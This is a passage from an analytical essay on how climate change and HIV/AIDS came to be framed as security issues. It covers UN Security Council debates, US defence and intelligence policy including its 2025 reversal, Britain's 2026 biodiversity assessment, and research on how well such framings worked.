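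To test this, she used a machine-learning model to classify what states said about climate change in speeches at the General Assembly's annual meetings from 1970 to 2014. In a summary for Columbia University's school of public affairs (SIPA), she reported that the permanent members were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to frame climate change as a security issue, and small island developing states were 6.4 points less likely. These differences are large, given that security concerns made up just over 15 percent of the climate debate.

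Arias found that island states often mention rising seas, but not in a way that suggests a role for the Council. The result therefore depends on how the model distinguished a threat to survival from a matter for the Security Council, which would be hard to do in a speech like the Maldivian minister's.

She added that the permanent members worry about the Council's legitimacy and avoid giving it a new subject against the wishes of most states. She used this to explain the 2021 veto. Most UN members had not described climate change as a security threat in their speeches, so she inferred that they would not want the Council to take a large role.

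The list of sponsors is hard to reconcile with that inference. The draft was sponsored by 113 of the UN's 193 members, including the Maldives and eleven of the twelve Pacific island states that had gone to the General Assembly in 2009, all except Kiribati. Russia and China did not vote for the draft, although they stood to gain as much institutional power as Britain and France, and an average for all five permanent members cannot explain this split.

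The theory can be defended. Arias's speeches end in 2014, and opinions may have changed over the next seven years. Sponsoring a resolution also takes little effort, and this one left negotiations over emissions where they were, so an island state could sign it without giving up much control. The islands' more ambitious efforts have gone through bodies where they have an equal vote. Vanuatu led a campaign in the General Assembly for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, and in July 2025 the court found that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system, which goes much further than any draft put before the Council.

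Control of the agenda explains India's position best. Tirumurti said almost exactly what the theory predicts a country without a permanent seat would say, and Kenya's wish for consensus also fits the theory. The theory explains Russia's position less well, because Russia's stated fear was outside interference in countries' internal affairs.

### What changed inside the UN

Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022) found that most of the earlier references to climate in peace operation mandates survived in the year after the veto, although opponents blocked several presidential statements over climate language. Russia was willing to accept a link between climate change and instability in one region, but not as a general rule. Days before the 2021 vote, it had offered a statement on the Sahel that mentioned climate change among the causes of instability there.

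To study how this happened, Cesare Scartozzi, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Tokyo, traced the subject through about 83,000 Council documents from 2001 to 2021 (*Climate Change in the UN Security Council*, 2022). He looked for securitization and for three quieter processes: "riskification", which is close to what risk framing means here; the mainstreaming of climate into routine work; and the "climatization" of security, in which security bodies begin to take account of climate in what they already do. When he presented his findings at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, he stressed how much the members agreed on (NUPI, *Climate Change in the United Nations Security Council*). All of them accepted that climate change may worsen security risks, and they generally agreed that the subject could fall within the Council's remit. The deadlock over a resolution thus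 hid a good deal of ordinary bureaucratic change, of the kind that critics of Wæver's focus on speeches would expect.

Much of that change has gone through the Climate Security Mechanism, which the UN set up in 2018. It brings together staff from the UN's political, peacekeeping, development and environment bodies, and places advisers with missions and regional organizations. By the end of 2025 it had ten advisers, in places including Somalia, South Sudan, Afghanistan and the Pacific. The mechanism's *CSM Annual Progress Report* (2026) lists 40 risk assessments and political analyses for 2025. It also mentions help with what it calls the world's first national plans on climate, peace and security, in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. These counts of documents don't show whether the work reduced conflict, such as fighting between herders and farmers over water.

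Between 2019 and 2025 the mechanism raised only $30.1 million of the $64.7 million it sought, or a little over $4 million a year. Germany provided more than half of the 2025 income, and France and Britain are the only permanent members among the 14 donors. Some advisers have helped with much larger sums from elsewhere, such as $100 million from the Green Climate Fund, an ordinary source of climate aid, for a project in Somalia. But the head of the UN Environment Programme, Inger Andersen, told the Council in November 2025 that people in severely conflict-affected countries had received only about $2 each in climate finance between 2014 and 2021, compared with $162 each in more stable countries.

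### The Council in 2025 and 2026

Andersen was speaking at the Council's first formal meeting on climate and security that year. Most of the activity had been informal. An expert group of Council members, formed before the 2021 vote, had met about Afghanistan, Haiti, Libya and several parts of Africa, often shortly before the Council renewed a mandate. Nine members had also maintained joint pledges to raise climate in the Council's work. In December 2025 Slovenia led the expert group on a six-day visit to Chad.

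The American position changed the most. The United States had co-sponsored the 2021 draft and had helped to develop the joint pledges in 2023, according to a footnote in a UN Security Council document (2024). At the November 2025 meeting, its representative wanted the UN to go "back to basics", according to the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict, Security Council Emphasizes Need*. Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025) now listed the United States, along with China and Russia, as a permanent member with strong reservations. China was the most flexible of the three, and suggested that the Council examine climate case by case in the conflicts already on its agenda.

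Supporters have adjusted their aims. *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, advised Denmark, then an elected member, to protect the wording in existing mandates rather than seek another general resolution. It also suggested that diplomats should, in some settings, speak of floods, droughts or food shortages instead of "climate change". That might get a mission the help it needs, but it would also give up the attention that calling climate change a security threat was supposed to attract.

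Even the existing wording depends on the UN having missions to apply it and people to staff them. DIIS warned that funding cuts to UN missions and a renewed focus on rearmament could erode what supporters had achieved. In October 2026 the Climate Security Mechanism was seeking $7 million by the end of the year to keep its staff through 2028.

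## Climate change in defence planning and its removal in the United States

The American objections at the Security Council in November 2025 followed a change in US policy. For about fifteen years, under presidents of both parties, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had treated climate change as something to plan for. In March 2025 the second Trump administration dropped it from the intelligence agencies' annual list of threats and ordered it removed from military planning. By then, treating climate change as a security issue had brought funding for some useful work, though little of it reduced emissions.

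### From an extreme scenario to routine planning

George H. W. Bush's administration acknowledged climate change as a security issue in 1991, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. National Security Heads Turn Away from Climate Research as Threats Mount*. The first widely known Pentagon study of the subject came twelve years later. The Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that studies long-term threats, asked two consultants to imagine an extreme case. In *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario*, Schwartz and Randall (2003) supposed that melting ice would shut down the ocean circulation that keeps northern Europe mild. In their scenario, the circulation begins to fail in 2010, and within ten years Europe has a climate like Siberia's and China suffers widespread famine. Pakistan, India and China, all nuclear-armed, skirmish over refugees and shared rivers.

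The consultants did not offer this as a forecast. The scientists they had interviewed told them that such changes would most likely affect only a few regions and might be considerably smaller. The consultants' advice was also milder than their scenario. They recommended better climate models, ways to identify the most vulnerable countries, improved water management and study of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, but did not recommend cutting emissions.

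The phrase "threat multiplier" came from CNA, a non-profit research organization that does much of its work for the US Navy. Sherri Goodman, formerly the Clinton administration's deputy under secretary of defense for environmental security, founded CNA's board of retired admirals and generals. The board first met in 2006, she told the Senate (Goodman (2014), in *The Cost of Inaction*). CNA published the board's first report in April 2007, the month of the Security Council's first climate debate. The report described climate change as a threat multiplier in some of the world's most volatile regions. For example, a poor government already fighting rebels has little money left for food aid when drought ruins the harvest.

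The phrase let officers discuss climate change without claiming that it causes wars, which the evidence only weakly supports. It also named no enemy. The retired officers urged the government to start limiting the danger at once, and pointed out that more efficient technology would reduce both emissions and dependence on foreign oil.

The same year, John Warner, a Republican senator, and Hillary Clinton, then a Democratic senator, added language to the 2008 defence authorization act that required the Pentagon to take climate change into account. The Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's four-yearly strategy statement, first addressed climate change directly in February 2010, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defense Department Says Climate Change is a Significant Threat to National Security* (2010). The 2014 review adopted the retired officers' phrase. In it, the Pentagon wrote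 that the effects of climate change would aggravate poverty, political instability and social tensions abroad, conditions that "can enable terrorist activity" (reprinted by the Center for Climate & Security, 2014). That spring CNA's board went further and called climate change a "catalyst for conflict" (Mogelgaard, *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth*, 2014).

The intelligence agencies began more cautiously. In their 2009 threat assessment they admitted that people had not traditionally seen climate change as a threat to national security, and that American farmers might even benefit at first. They expected climate change to endanger the United States mainly through its effects on other countries. The subject stayed in the assessments during Donald Trump's first term. In 2018 the agencies wrote that warming, pollution and water scarcity could lead to economic and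 social discontent, "and possibly upheaval". In 2021, under President Biden, they produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of document, on climate change.

### The removal in 2025 and 2026

In early March 2025 the Pentagon announced it was cancelling 91 studies on climate and other social questions, which it said would save $30 million. Some were about whether a hotter planet would make African countries less stable, and others were about migration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap" (Waldman 2025, *Pentagon starts purging 'climate change crap'*). Later that month he ordered a review of mission statements and planning documents to remove references to climate change. His memo made exceptions for protecting bases from extreme weather and for assessing how weather affects operations (Scientific American,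 *Hegseth Orders Elimination of Climate Defense Planning*).

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented a threat assessment that did not mention climate change. Erin Sikorsky of the Center for Climate and Security, which promotes work on the subject, noted that it was the first in more than a decade to leave it out (Sikorsky (2025), *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate*). Gabbard told senators that she had focused on the most extreme and direct threats. According to TIME, she said she did not recall telling the agencies to avoid the subject. Later that year she gutted the National Intelligence Council office that covered climate and the environment, and accused it of pushing a political agenda.

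In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) again left climate change out. The introduction limits the assessment to the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year, and the foreword cautions against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. This principle is reasonable, and close to Deudney's complaint that the word "security" can cover too much, but it does not explain the change, because the agencies' 2018 and 2019 warnings also concerned the year ahead and both included climate change. The 2026 assessment has a section on the Arctic that mentions the region's growing accessibility but, as Sikorsky (2026) noted in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, does not explain why the region is becoming more accessible.

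Former officials have continued to argue for planning, sometimes in different words. In July 2026 John Conger, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, argued in *El Nino is a threat indicator* that the El Niño forecast gave commanders months of notice before disruption (Conger, 2026). El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather around the world. His approach resembles the Danish institute's advice to speak of floods and droughts at the Security Council. It suits an administration that accepts planning for the weather, but a seasonal forecast doesn't help anyone choose the site of a new base.

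### What the framing paid for

Protecting military bases had the most obvious benefit. The Department of Defense's *Climate Adaptation Plan 2024–2027* (2024) put the damage and recovery costs from extreme weather over the previous decade at tens of billions of dollars. In 2018, for example, Hurricane Michael wrecked much of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Commanders want hangars that can survive a storm, whatever they think about the cause of warming, which probably explains why Hegseth exempted this work. But Will Rogers, a former Army climate adviser, told Scientific American that the military designs buildings to last 50 years, and that the climate will be different by then. Without climate projections, engineers may design these buildings to withstand only the kinds of storms that have occurred in the past.

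The framing also supported intelligence analysis and research into unstable regions. These were easier to cancel, even though they cost little compared with storm damage. Like the foreign environmental aid of the 1990s, they had few local beneficiaries to defend them in Congress.

Supporters had also hoped that security arguments would help Congress pass limits on emissions. *Security in Climate Change Discourse* (Hayes and Knox-Hayes, 2014) covers this effort in 2008 and 2009, when President Obama, Clinton, Warner and others repeatedly called climate change a threat to national security. The study draws on speeches, documents and interviews with 26 policymakers in the United States and Europe. Congressional staff said that security was easier to explain than climate science and could help get a bill through the Senate, where a minority can block legislation. One said that a climate policy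 was more likely to pass if it looked like an energy security policy.

The House of Representatives passed a climate bill in 2009, but the Senate did not. Hayes and Knox-Hayes concluded that the security argument had given the military a larger role without winning over the public. In a June 2008 poll, only 8 percent of respondents named climate change as the top priority. That poll came before most of the speeches, so it is better evidence of why politicians tried the argument than of whether it worked. Hayes and Knox-Hayes also cite research finding that Americans had still not accepted climate change as a priority by 2010.

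European leaders talked mostly about science, leadership and economic opportunity, and adopted stronger policies than the United States did. The paper does not claim that the different language caused the different results. European officials had more public support than American officials and faced fewer points at which opponents could stop a law, so they had less need to invoke security. American politicians may have turned to security partly because ordinary politics had failed. Congress eventually passed a large climate law in 2022, made up mainly of subsidies and tax credits for clean energy, but a later Congress repealed many of them in 2025. The economic argument therefore achieved more than the security argument had, but it did not guarantee a lasting policy either.

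Tying climate to energy security was risky because a country can reduce its dependence on foreign oil by drilling at home as well as by building wind farms. Nyman argues in *Rethinking energy, climate and security* that American officials treat energy security as national security and rank it above climate, and that many policies adopted for the sake of energy security therefore make climate change worse.

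A comparison of four countries suggests that the kind of security claim affects the policy that follows. In *The Securitisation of Climate Change*, Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann (2016) classified claims by whether they concerned danger to a territory, individual people or the planet, and by whether the danger was immediate or a more diffuse risk. They compared the United States with Germany and Mexico with Turkey, because each pair had similar incomes but different climate policies. In the United States, most claims concerned danger to the country's territory and mainly led the military to adapt. In Germany, they more often concerned danger to individuals and helped to justify emission cuts and development aid, according to the project summary published by the German Research Foundation (DFG's *Die Versicherheitlichung von Klimawandel*). Mexico had a weaker version of the German pattern. In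 Turkey, the security claims failed and climate policy stayed weak.

This is the best evidence that a security framing can support emission cuts, but it covers only four countries, too few to settle the question. Germany and the United States were also less alike than their pairing implies. Americans emitted nearly twice as much carbon per person as Germans in the study's figures, and Germany had an influential Green party. Rita Floyd, who had set out the conditions for justified securitization, objected in *Global climate security governance* (Floyd, 2015) that different organizations adopt different versions of climate security, and that not all of them make the climate safer for people.

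The Pentagon eventually tried to cut its own emissions. Its 2024 plan included net-zero bases and vehicle fleets alongside adaptation, and it was developing hybrid vehicles that use less fuel and are harder for an enemy to detect by their heat. Richard Kidd, another former Pentagon official, told Waldman that clean technology had great operational advantages. But Bret Strogen, an Army energy adviser in Trump's first term, thought that reducing emissions was not the department's job and that the Biden administration's push may have made other programmes a target. Conger's slogan was "missions and not emissions". This is a good argument for protecting bases, but it means accepting that the military's climate work will do little about the cause of climate change.

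### Borders and "climate refugees"

The 2003 scenario already treated migrants as part of the threat. Schwartz and Randall expected the United States and Australia to build "defensive fortresses" around themselves, and imagined stronger American borders holding back "unwanted starving immigrants" from the Caribbean, Mexico and South America. In their timeline, the Pentagon is managing the borders by 2020. The retired officers at CNA used calmer language in 2007, but also warned that the United States and Europe might face growing pressure to accept large numbers of migrants and refugees.

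Many writers called these people "climate refugees", although the 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who flee persecution and does not mention drought. In *Rethinking climate refugees and climate conflict* (2010), Betsy Hartmann traced the idea to an older story in which growing numbers of poor farmers ruin their land, then move away and cause violence. She feared the idea would give the military a larger role in development aid. Giovanni Bettini, in *Climate Barbarians at the Gate?* (2013), criticized apocalyptic accounts of climate refugees even when humanitarian groups used them to win sympathy. He thought these accounts obscured the political causes of migration and could encourage the fear of migrants that the groups opposed. Ingrid Boas and colleagues argued in *Climate migration myths* (2019) that research does not support predictions of mass migration to rich countries, because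 people who move for environmental reasons mostly travel short distances within their own region.

Defenders of the framing reply that some migration across borders does have environmental causes, and that governments should prepare for it. A study cited by TIME supports them: it found that more migrants from Mexican farming regions settled in the United States after extreme drought. TIME also reported that weather disasters caused more than half of the new internal displacements recorded in 2023. That figure shows how large the problem is, but it counts people who stayed in their own countries, as Boas and her colleagues would expect. The German case is a stronger defence, because concern for the people in danger helped to justify development aid there. The link between climate and migration can therefore be used to argue for helping migrants as well as for keeping them out, depending on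 whether the speaker wants to protect them or the border.

The United States government remained concerned about the border after its concern about climate change had faded. In its chapter on border security, the 2026 threat assessment mentions extreme weather as a cause of migration, especially from Central America. By then the Pentagon had cancelled research on how climate change affects migration. This is partly what the critics feared, though they can hardly blame the climate framing for a border policy that the administration justified mainly by crime and illegal immigration.

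### Whether security messages persuade the public

Advocates hoped that presenting climate change as a threat to national security would appeal to conservatives who distrusted environmentalists. Teresa Myers and colleagues tested this in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012). In December 2010, they had 1,127 Americans from a nationally representative panel each read one of three news articles about climate change, presenting it as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to make readers feel hopeful. The security article appeared to anger some of the people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, who were the readers advocates most needed to persuade. However, the experiment measured emotions, and readers who were angered may still support climate policy.

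In *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (2017), Shane Singh and Meili Swanson compared messages about national security, human rights and the environment. They found no overall effect on how important people thought climate policy was, though some messages made Republicans and people on the political right consider it less important. The weak results may not be limited to security messages. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested arguments about jobs, health and community in two experiments with a total of 1,675 people. None of these arguments reliably increased support.

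All three studies gave people a short text, whereas a real campaign repeats its message for years through speakers the audience may trust. The studies are therefore weak evidence about what a president or a retired general could achieve over time, but they are some evidence that changing the wording is not enough. The threat multiplier idea seems to have persuaded a smaller audience of officers, intelligence analysts and members of Congress, which makes the American case one of partial securitization. That audience could put climate change into planning documents, but a new administration could remove it without much public resistance.

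### Britain's assessment of ecosystem collapse

While American agencies were dropping the subject, Britain was preparing an assessment of the danger from the loss of species and ecosystems. The environment department led the work, with expertise from the Ministry of Defence and the Joint Intelligence Committee, according to The Ecologist's *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'*. The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) covers a reasonable worst case and, like other intelligence assessments, gives a level of confidence for each judgement:

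- With high confidence, the analysts judged that the degradation and collapse of ecosystems threaten British security and prosperity, and that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse.
- With moderate confidence, they expected the consequences to include instability, conflict, migration and competition for resources. They thought Britain unlikely to maintain its food security if countries competed for food, unless it made its supplies much more resilient.
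- With low confidence, they saw a "realistic possibility", defined as a chance of about 40 to just under 50 percent, that coral reefs in South East Asia and the boreal forests would begin to collapse from 2030. Rainforests and mangroves might follow from 2050.

The analysts were most confident about the biology. They had moderate confidence in the human costs and less in the security risks, which are what make this a national security document. The six regions they considered critical for Britain, including the Amazon, the Congo Basin and the Himalayas, are all abroad. This recalls Deudney's worry that a security framing directs attention to foreigners, but the analysts also described Britain's own weaknesses. The country imports 40 percent of its food and could not produce enough to feed its population on current diets. They concluded that protecting and restoring ecosystems was easier,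 cheaper and more reliable than depending on new food technology.

The government had been due to publish the assessment before the UN climate conference of November 2025, but released it in January 2026, after the think tank Green Alliance had made a freedom of information request. The public version abridged a fuller assessment leaked to *The Times*, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *New Environmental Intelligence Assessment Points to 'Catastrophic' Security Risks*. The government denied any delay and said that it had been completing its usual clearance procedures. Even a government that accepts the security argument may therefore be slow to publicize it, perhaps because a frightening assessment leads people to ask what ministers intend to do. In its statement to *The Ecologist*, the government promised to use the findings in its resilience planning and described Britain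 as one of the most food-secure countries in the world, but announced no new spending or law.

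## The Security Council and HIV/AIDS from 2000

The Security Council discussed a disease seven years before it discussed climate change. Its first meeting of 2000, on 10 January, was about HIV/AIDS in Africa. In more than 4,000 earlier meetings, it had never taken up a health issue. HIV is a virus that spreads mainly through sex, shared needles, and from mother to child. Without treatment, it gradually destroys the immune system, and this late stage is called AIDS. From 1996, antiretroviral drugs made the infection manageable in rich countries, but in 2000 they cost about $10,000 per patient a year, which hardly anyone in Africa could afford.

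### How AIDS reached the White House and the Council

Feldbaum (2009), in *The HIV/AIDS – National Security Nexus*, described the American side of these events, partly from interviews with the officials involved. In 1995 an Ebola outbreak in Zaire and the film *Outbreak* had made officials in Washington nervous about exotic diseases, and President Clinton ordered a review of the danger. When a State Department colleague asked R. P. Eddy, who ran the review, whether he had considered AIDS, Eddy almost laughed. The presidential directive that followed in 1996 still mentioned HIV/AIDS, alongside Ebola and drug-resistant tuberculosis.

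Two years later Ken Bernard, a public health doctor, became the first adviser on health at the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and security policy. Colleagues asked him to look at their sore knees, and he removed "MD" from his business card so they would treat him as a policymaker. Bernard believed that a security issue attracted money faster than a health issue, and pressed the intelligence agencies to finish a stalled study of infectious disease.

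US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on infectious diseases in 1999 and released a public version in January 2000. The analysts wrote that these diseases would complicate American and global security over the next 20 years. They put HIV infection at 40 to 60 percent in the armies of Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and warned that a generation of orphans might become radicalized. The project's director explained that they did not call AIDS a direct threat to the United States because the agencies would never have agreed on that. Their evidence about political collapse was thin. They cited research that linked infant deaths to political crises, although the researchers had denied that one directly caused the other.

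In April 2000 the *Washington Post* reported that the administration had formally designated AIDS a threat to national security. The president's press secretary admitted that no procedure for doing this existed. But AIDS activists were disrupting Vice President Gore's presidential campaign over the price of drugs in Africa, and the White House did not want to appear to play down the disease, so it adopted the newspaper's claim. Feldbaum regards this as the moment when AIDS became securitized in the United States. Trent Lott, who led the Republicans in the Senate, rejected the claim outright. A conservative columnist objected that if everything is a national security problem then nothing is, much as Deudney had argued about the environment.

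Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, brought HIV/AIDS to the Security Council. In December 1999 he toured southern Africa and visited a centre in Lusaka, Zambia, where orphans got a meal and some schooling before returning to the streets to sleep. He telephoned Secretary-General Kofi Annan on the flight home to ask for a Council meeting. Annan replied that AIDS was not a security issue. Feldbaum found that Holbrooke was shocked by what he had seen and thought the Council could raise the disease's profile, but that he also wanted African votes for a cut in American dues to the UN and hoped to become Gore's secretary of state. Floyd's requirement of sincere intention is hard to apply here, because Holbrooke may well have been both sincere about AIDS and ambitious.

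Eddy, by then Holbrooke's deputy, invited military attachés to discuss the plan. African officers had told him in private that the virus was devastating their armies, but in a crowded UN conference room they called the American position paternalistic. France, Russia and China also objected. The Americans then argued that the issue fell within the Council's existing duties, because the Council sends peacekeepers to war zones and peacekeepers might catch or spread HIV. Eddy later admitted that this link was "overblown".

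Gore chaired the January meeting and told the Council that AIDS threatened "the very institutions that define and defend the character of a society" (quoted in Smith and Whiteside, 2010, *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*). Namibia's representative answered that the disease was not within the Council's purview. The Russian and Chinese representatives attended both sessions but did not speak.

### What Resolution 1308 required

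The Council adopted Resolution 1308 unanimously on 17 July 2000. In the resolution's best-known passage, which is in the preamble, the Council stressed that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". Rushton (2009) pointed out in *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System* that diplomats often put into a preamble what members will not accept in the operative paragraphs, where the Council states what it wants done.

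The operative paragraphs dealt almost entirely with peacekeepers. The Council asked the Secretary-General to arrange training on HIV for them, and encouraged governments to offer their troops education, voluntary and confidential testing, and treatment. It made no demands of member states. Two days before the vote, the draft still ended with a decision to keep the subject on the Council's agenda, but in the final text the Council only expressed "keen interest" in further discussion among UN bodies, governments and industry.

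British telegrams that Rushton obtained show that a state could vote for the resolution without being convinced that it belonged before the Council. The Foreign Office told its diplomats that the text did not obviously fall within the Council's competence, but that they should keep supporting the Americans anyway. Other members worried about control of the agenda, a concern that later came up over climate change. Vetoing a resolution on HIV/AIDS would have been embarrassing, and many of the countries that supplied peacekeepers appear to have disliked the resolution without being able to stop it.

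The UN could not do much even for peacekeepers, because it cannot order governments to test their soldiers. Its peacekeeping department did almost nothing for six months, until Holbrooke criticized it in public. By 2005 the large missions had full-time AIDS advisers, condoms and free voluntary testing. One commander reportedly burned a shipment of condoms. The resolution also gave governments a new argument against missions they disliked. In 2001 Eritrea asked the Council to keep HIV-positive peacekeepers off its border with Ethiopia. The Council refused, and Feldbaum thinks the request was partly meant to stall.

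### The evidence about armies, states and war

Supporters of the resolution claimed that AIDS depletes armies, that it destabilizes states, and that war and peacekeepers spread it. All three security claims looked weaker by the mid-2000s.

The claim about armies depended on infection rates. In 1998 UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on the disease, wrote that soldiers in peacetime generally had two to five times as many sexually transmitted infections as civilians. It based this on American experience in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and on a 1995 survey of the Zimbabwean and other armies. The American figures for Angola and Congo came from a classified study whose methods outsiders could not check. Feldbaum, Lee and Patel (2006) reported in *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS* that more recent estimates put infection among soldiers at or slightly above the civilian rate.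 They added that some analysts had confused HIV with AIDS. The difference matters because a conscript who catches the virus at 19 will usually have left the army before he falls ill.

*AIDS, Security and the Military in Africa* (2006), by Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae, a former chief of staff of Ethiopia's army, found that many of the early claims lacked good evidence and that armies could cope with the epidemic better than the warnings had implied. The warnings are more convincing for experienced sergeants and officers, who serve long enough to become ill and take years to replace. By then, AIDS had become the leading cause of death in some African military and police forces.

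There was even less evidence that AIDS brings down states. At the July 2000 meeting, Malawi's ambassador pointed out that four of the worst-affected countries, Malawi, Botswana, Zimbabwe and South Africa, had been free of conflict for at least a decade. The American analysts had expected 42 million AIDS orphans by 2010. Whiteside and Smith (2009), in *Exceptional epidemics*, put the number in sub-Saharan Africa, where most AIDS orphans lived, at 11.6 million in 2007. Relatives took in most of these children, and research did not show that the orphans turned to crime.

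The epidemic still killed an enormous number of people. Life expectancy in Botswana fell from 56 years in the early 1970s to under 47 in the early 2000s, but the country remained a stable democracy. A disease can evidently kill a large part of a population without threatening the state, so national security is a poor measure of how much a disease matters. The prediction of collapse was also never fully tested, because the Council had warned of what might happen "if unchecked", and cheap drugs became available.

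Some evidence supported the claim that war and peacekeepers spread HIV. In unpublished data, the infection rate among Nigerian peacekeepers in Sierra Leone rose from 7 to 15 percent over deployments of up to three years. Many people blamed the UN mission in Cambodia for spreading HIV there in the early 1990s, but nobody can compare rates before and after the mission because Cambodia didn't complete its first round of HIV surveillance until 1995, after the mission had left. War can also slow an epidemic by closing roads and keeping people from travelling. In 2007 Paul Spiegel and colleagues examined surveys from seven African countries affected by conflict and did not find that fighting had raised infection rates.

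*HIV/AIDS and security* (2006), by Colin McInnes, examined the claims behind Resolution 1308 and found the links between HIV/AIDS and security more complicated and less well established than the Council had suggested. The harshest criticism came in a 2005 report for UNAIDS by Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins of the London School of Economics. They complained of "factoids", opinions that writers had copied from one another until they were treated as facts.

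### A security issue to some audiences and not to others

In *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory* (2013), McInnes and Rushton used this history to revise the theory in three ways. The original model has one speaker and one audience. They argued that AIDS had several linked audiences, and that the same people could be an audience at one moment and speakers at the next. Holbrooke first had to win over Gore, who then made the case to the Council. The Council's acceptance then became an argument elsewhere. Rushton's earlier paper had noted that when UNAIDS described AIDS as a security problem in its 2000 global report, its main source was the Security Council. A claim can therefore gain strength as it passes between audiences, even if nobody adds evidence, which is an answer to Stritzel's question of what follows if there are several audiences.

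They also argued that securitization is a matter of degree, and that the degree can differ between audiences. The UN General Assembly held a special session on AIDS in June 2001, less than a year after the resolution. Rushton read the speeches of all 182 states that spoke and found that only 32 mentioned national or international security. Almost every speaker called AIDS a threat to economic development. None of the developing countries' representatives said that the disease endangered the stability of their own state, which is understandable because few governments want to say they are losing control. In UNAIDS's 2002 report, Rushton counted 10 uses of "security" meaning national or international security and 66 of "development". By 2008 the figures were 4 and 80. Word counts are a crude measure, but the gap is large. AIDS is therefore a clear case of partial securitization, strongest in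 Washington and weak in most other capitals.

Their third revision concerned evidence. Wæver's focus on whether an audience accepts a claim can make its accuracy seem unimportant, but the claims about AIDS included statements that researchers could check, such as the infection rate in an army. McInnes and Rushton argued that doubts about the accuracy of such claims helped to undo the securitization of AIDS. The Council had met on the subject in 2001, 2003 and 2005, but not in 2007, and McInnes thought that Barnett and Prins's report had contributed directly to the lapse. Members may also have felt that they had dealt with the peacekeeping issue. The Council returned to AIDS in 2011 with Resolution 1983, which again concentrated on peacekeeping and sexual violence in war.

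### Where the money came from

International funding to fight AIDS was $300 million to $400 million a year between 1996 and 1999 and began to rise steeply in 2000. American funding to fight AIDS abroad, including research, grew from about $300 million in 1999 to more than $1 billion in 2002 and $2.5 billion in 2005. Whiteside and Smith put worldwide funding for 2008 at $13.7 billion.

The timing is consistent with the security explanation, but also with others. In the same month as Resolution 1308, the International AIDS Conference in Durban called for treatment in poor countries and lower drug prices. Generic manufacturers in India and Brazil then helped cut the annual cost of treatment per patient from about $10,000 to $350 within a few years. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières showed that treatment programmes could work in poor places, and researchers found that poor patients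 took their pills as reliably as rich ones. By 2003, donors could no longer credibly say, as they could in 1999, that treating Africans was impossible.

British aid for AIDS also began to rise in 2000, though by less, and Feldbaum found that the government never treated the disease as a threat to British security. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, set up in 2002, resulted from the General Assembly's special session, where speakers had said little about security.

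As a candidate for US president, George W. Bush said that Africa did not fit into the national strategic interest, and his administration abolished Bernard's post on its first day. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, nevertheless called AIDS "a clear and present danger to the world" in 2001. In January 2003 Bush announced the largest programme, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), worth $15 billion over five years. He described it as "a work of mercy" and did not mention security.

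The design of PEPFAR supports his account. In 2002, intelligence analysts had warned about a "next wave" of AIDS in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China, which they considered strategically important. Only Nigeria and Ethiopia were among PEPFAR's 15 focus countries. Officials chose the 15 because they had high infection rates and clinics that could deliver treatment. The planners had mainly asked whether the drugs were affordable and whether large-scale treatment would work in Africa. Conservative Christians, including Senator Jesse Helms, had lobbied for action on humanitarian grounds. Several people Feldbaum interviewed also thought Bush wanted to soften the United States' image before invading Iraq.

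Feldbaum concluded that the security argument brought AIDS to the attention of presidents, who then acted mainly for other reasons. This is plausible for the United States, where years of humanitarian appeals had produced little, but it is hard to prove because falling drug prices and protests were also putting pressure on the same officials at the time. The security argument probably explains some of the early increase in funding and the access its advocates gained, but much less of the billions that followed.

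By 2024 the United States had spent more than $110 billion through PEPFAR, and the State Department credited it with saving about 25 million lives. The estimate of lives saved depends on modelling what would have happened without the programme. In an early independent study, Eran Bendavid and Jayanta Bhattacharya (2009) compared PEPFAR's African focus countries with other African countries and estimated that the programme had prevented about 1.2 million deaths between 2004 and 2007. Even if the official figure is too high, few foreign aid programmes have saved as many lives.

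### Elbe's dilemma

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe accepted that the security framing could bring attention and money to AIDS. He thought it could also do harm:

- It might shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which can override the civil liberties of people with HIV.
- Help for other countries might come to depend on the donor's national interest instead of altruism.
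- Governments might give treatment first to their soldiers and elites, because these people maintain security.
- Presenting the illness as an overwhelming threat might undo efforts to make people see it as an ordinary disease.

Elbe did not think securitization theory could settle whether the gains were worth the dangers. He hoped people who knew about the dangers would at least choose their arguments more carefully.

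Some of what he feared happened. American and other governments kept data on infected soldiers secret, which made it harder to plan prevention for them and for the civilians they met. Sudan announced an "AIDS-free policy" for African Union troops in Darfur, as Eritrea had tried to do on its border. A Pentagon programme that began with nine African armies in 2001 was helping militaries in 71 countries by 2005. But it was much smaller than PEPFAR, and it reached soldiers whom civilian health programmes had often ignored. The shift of money to strategically important countries that he feared did not happen on a large scale, mainly because PEPFAR's planners had not based their decisions on security.

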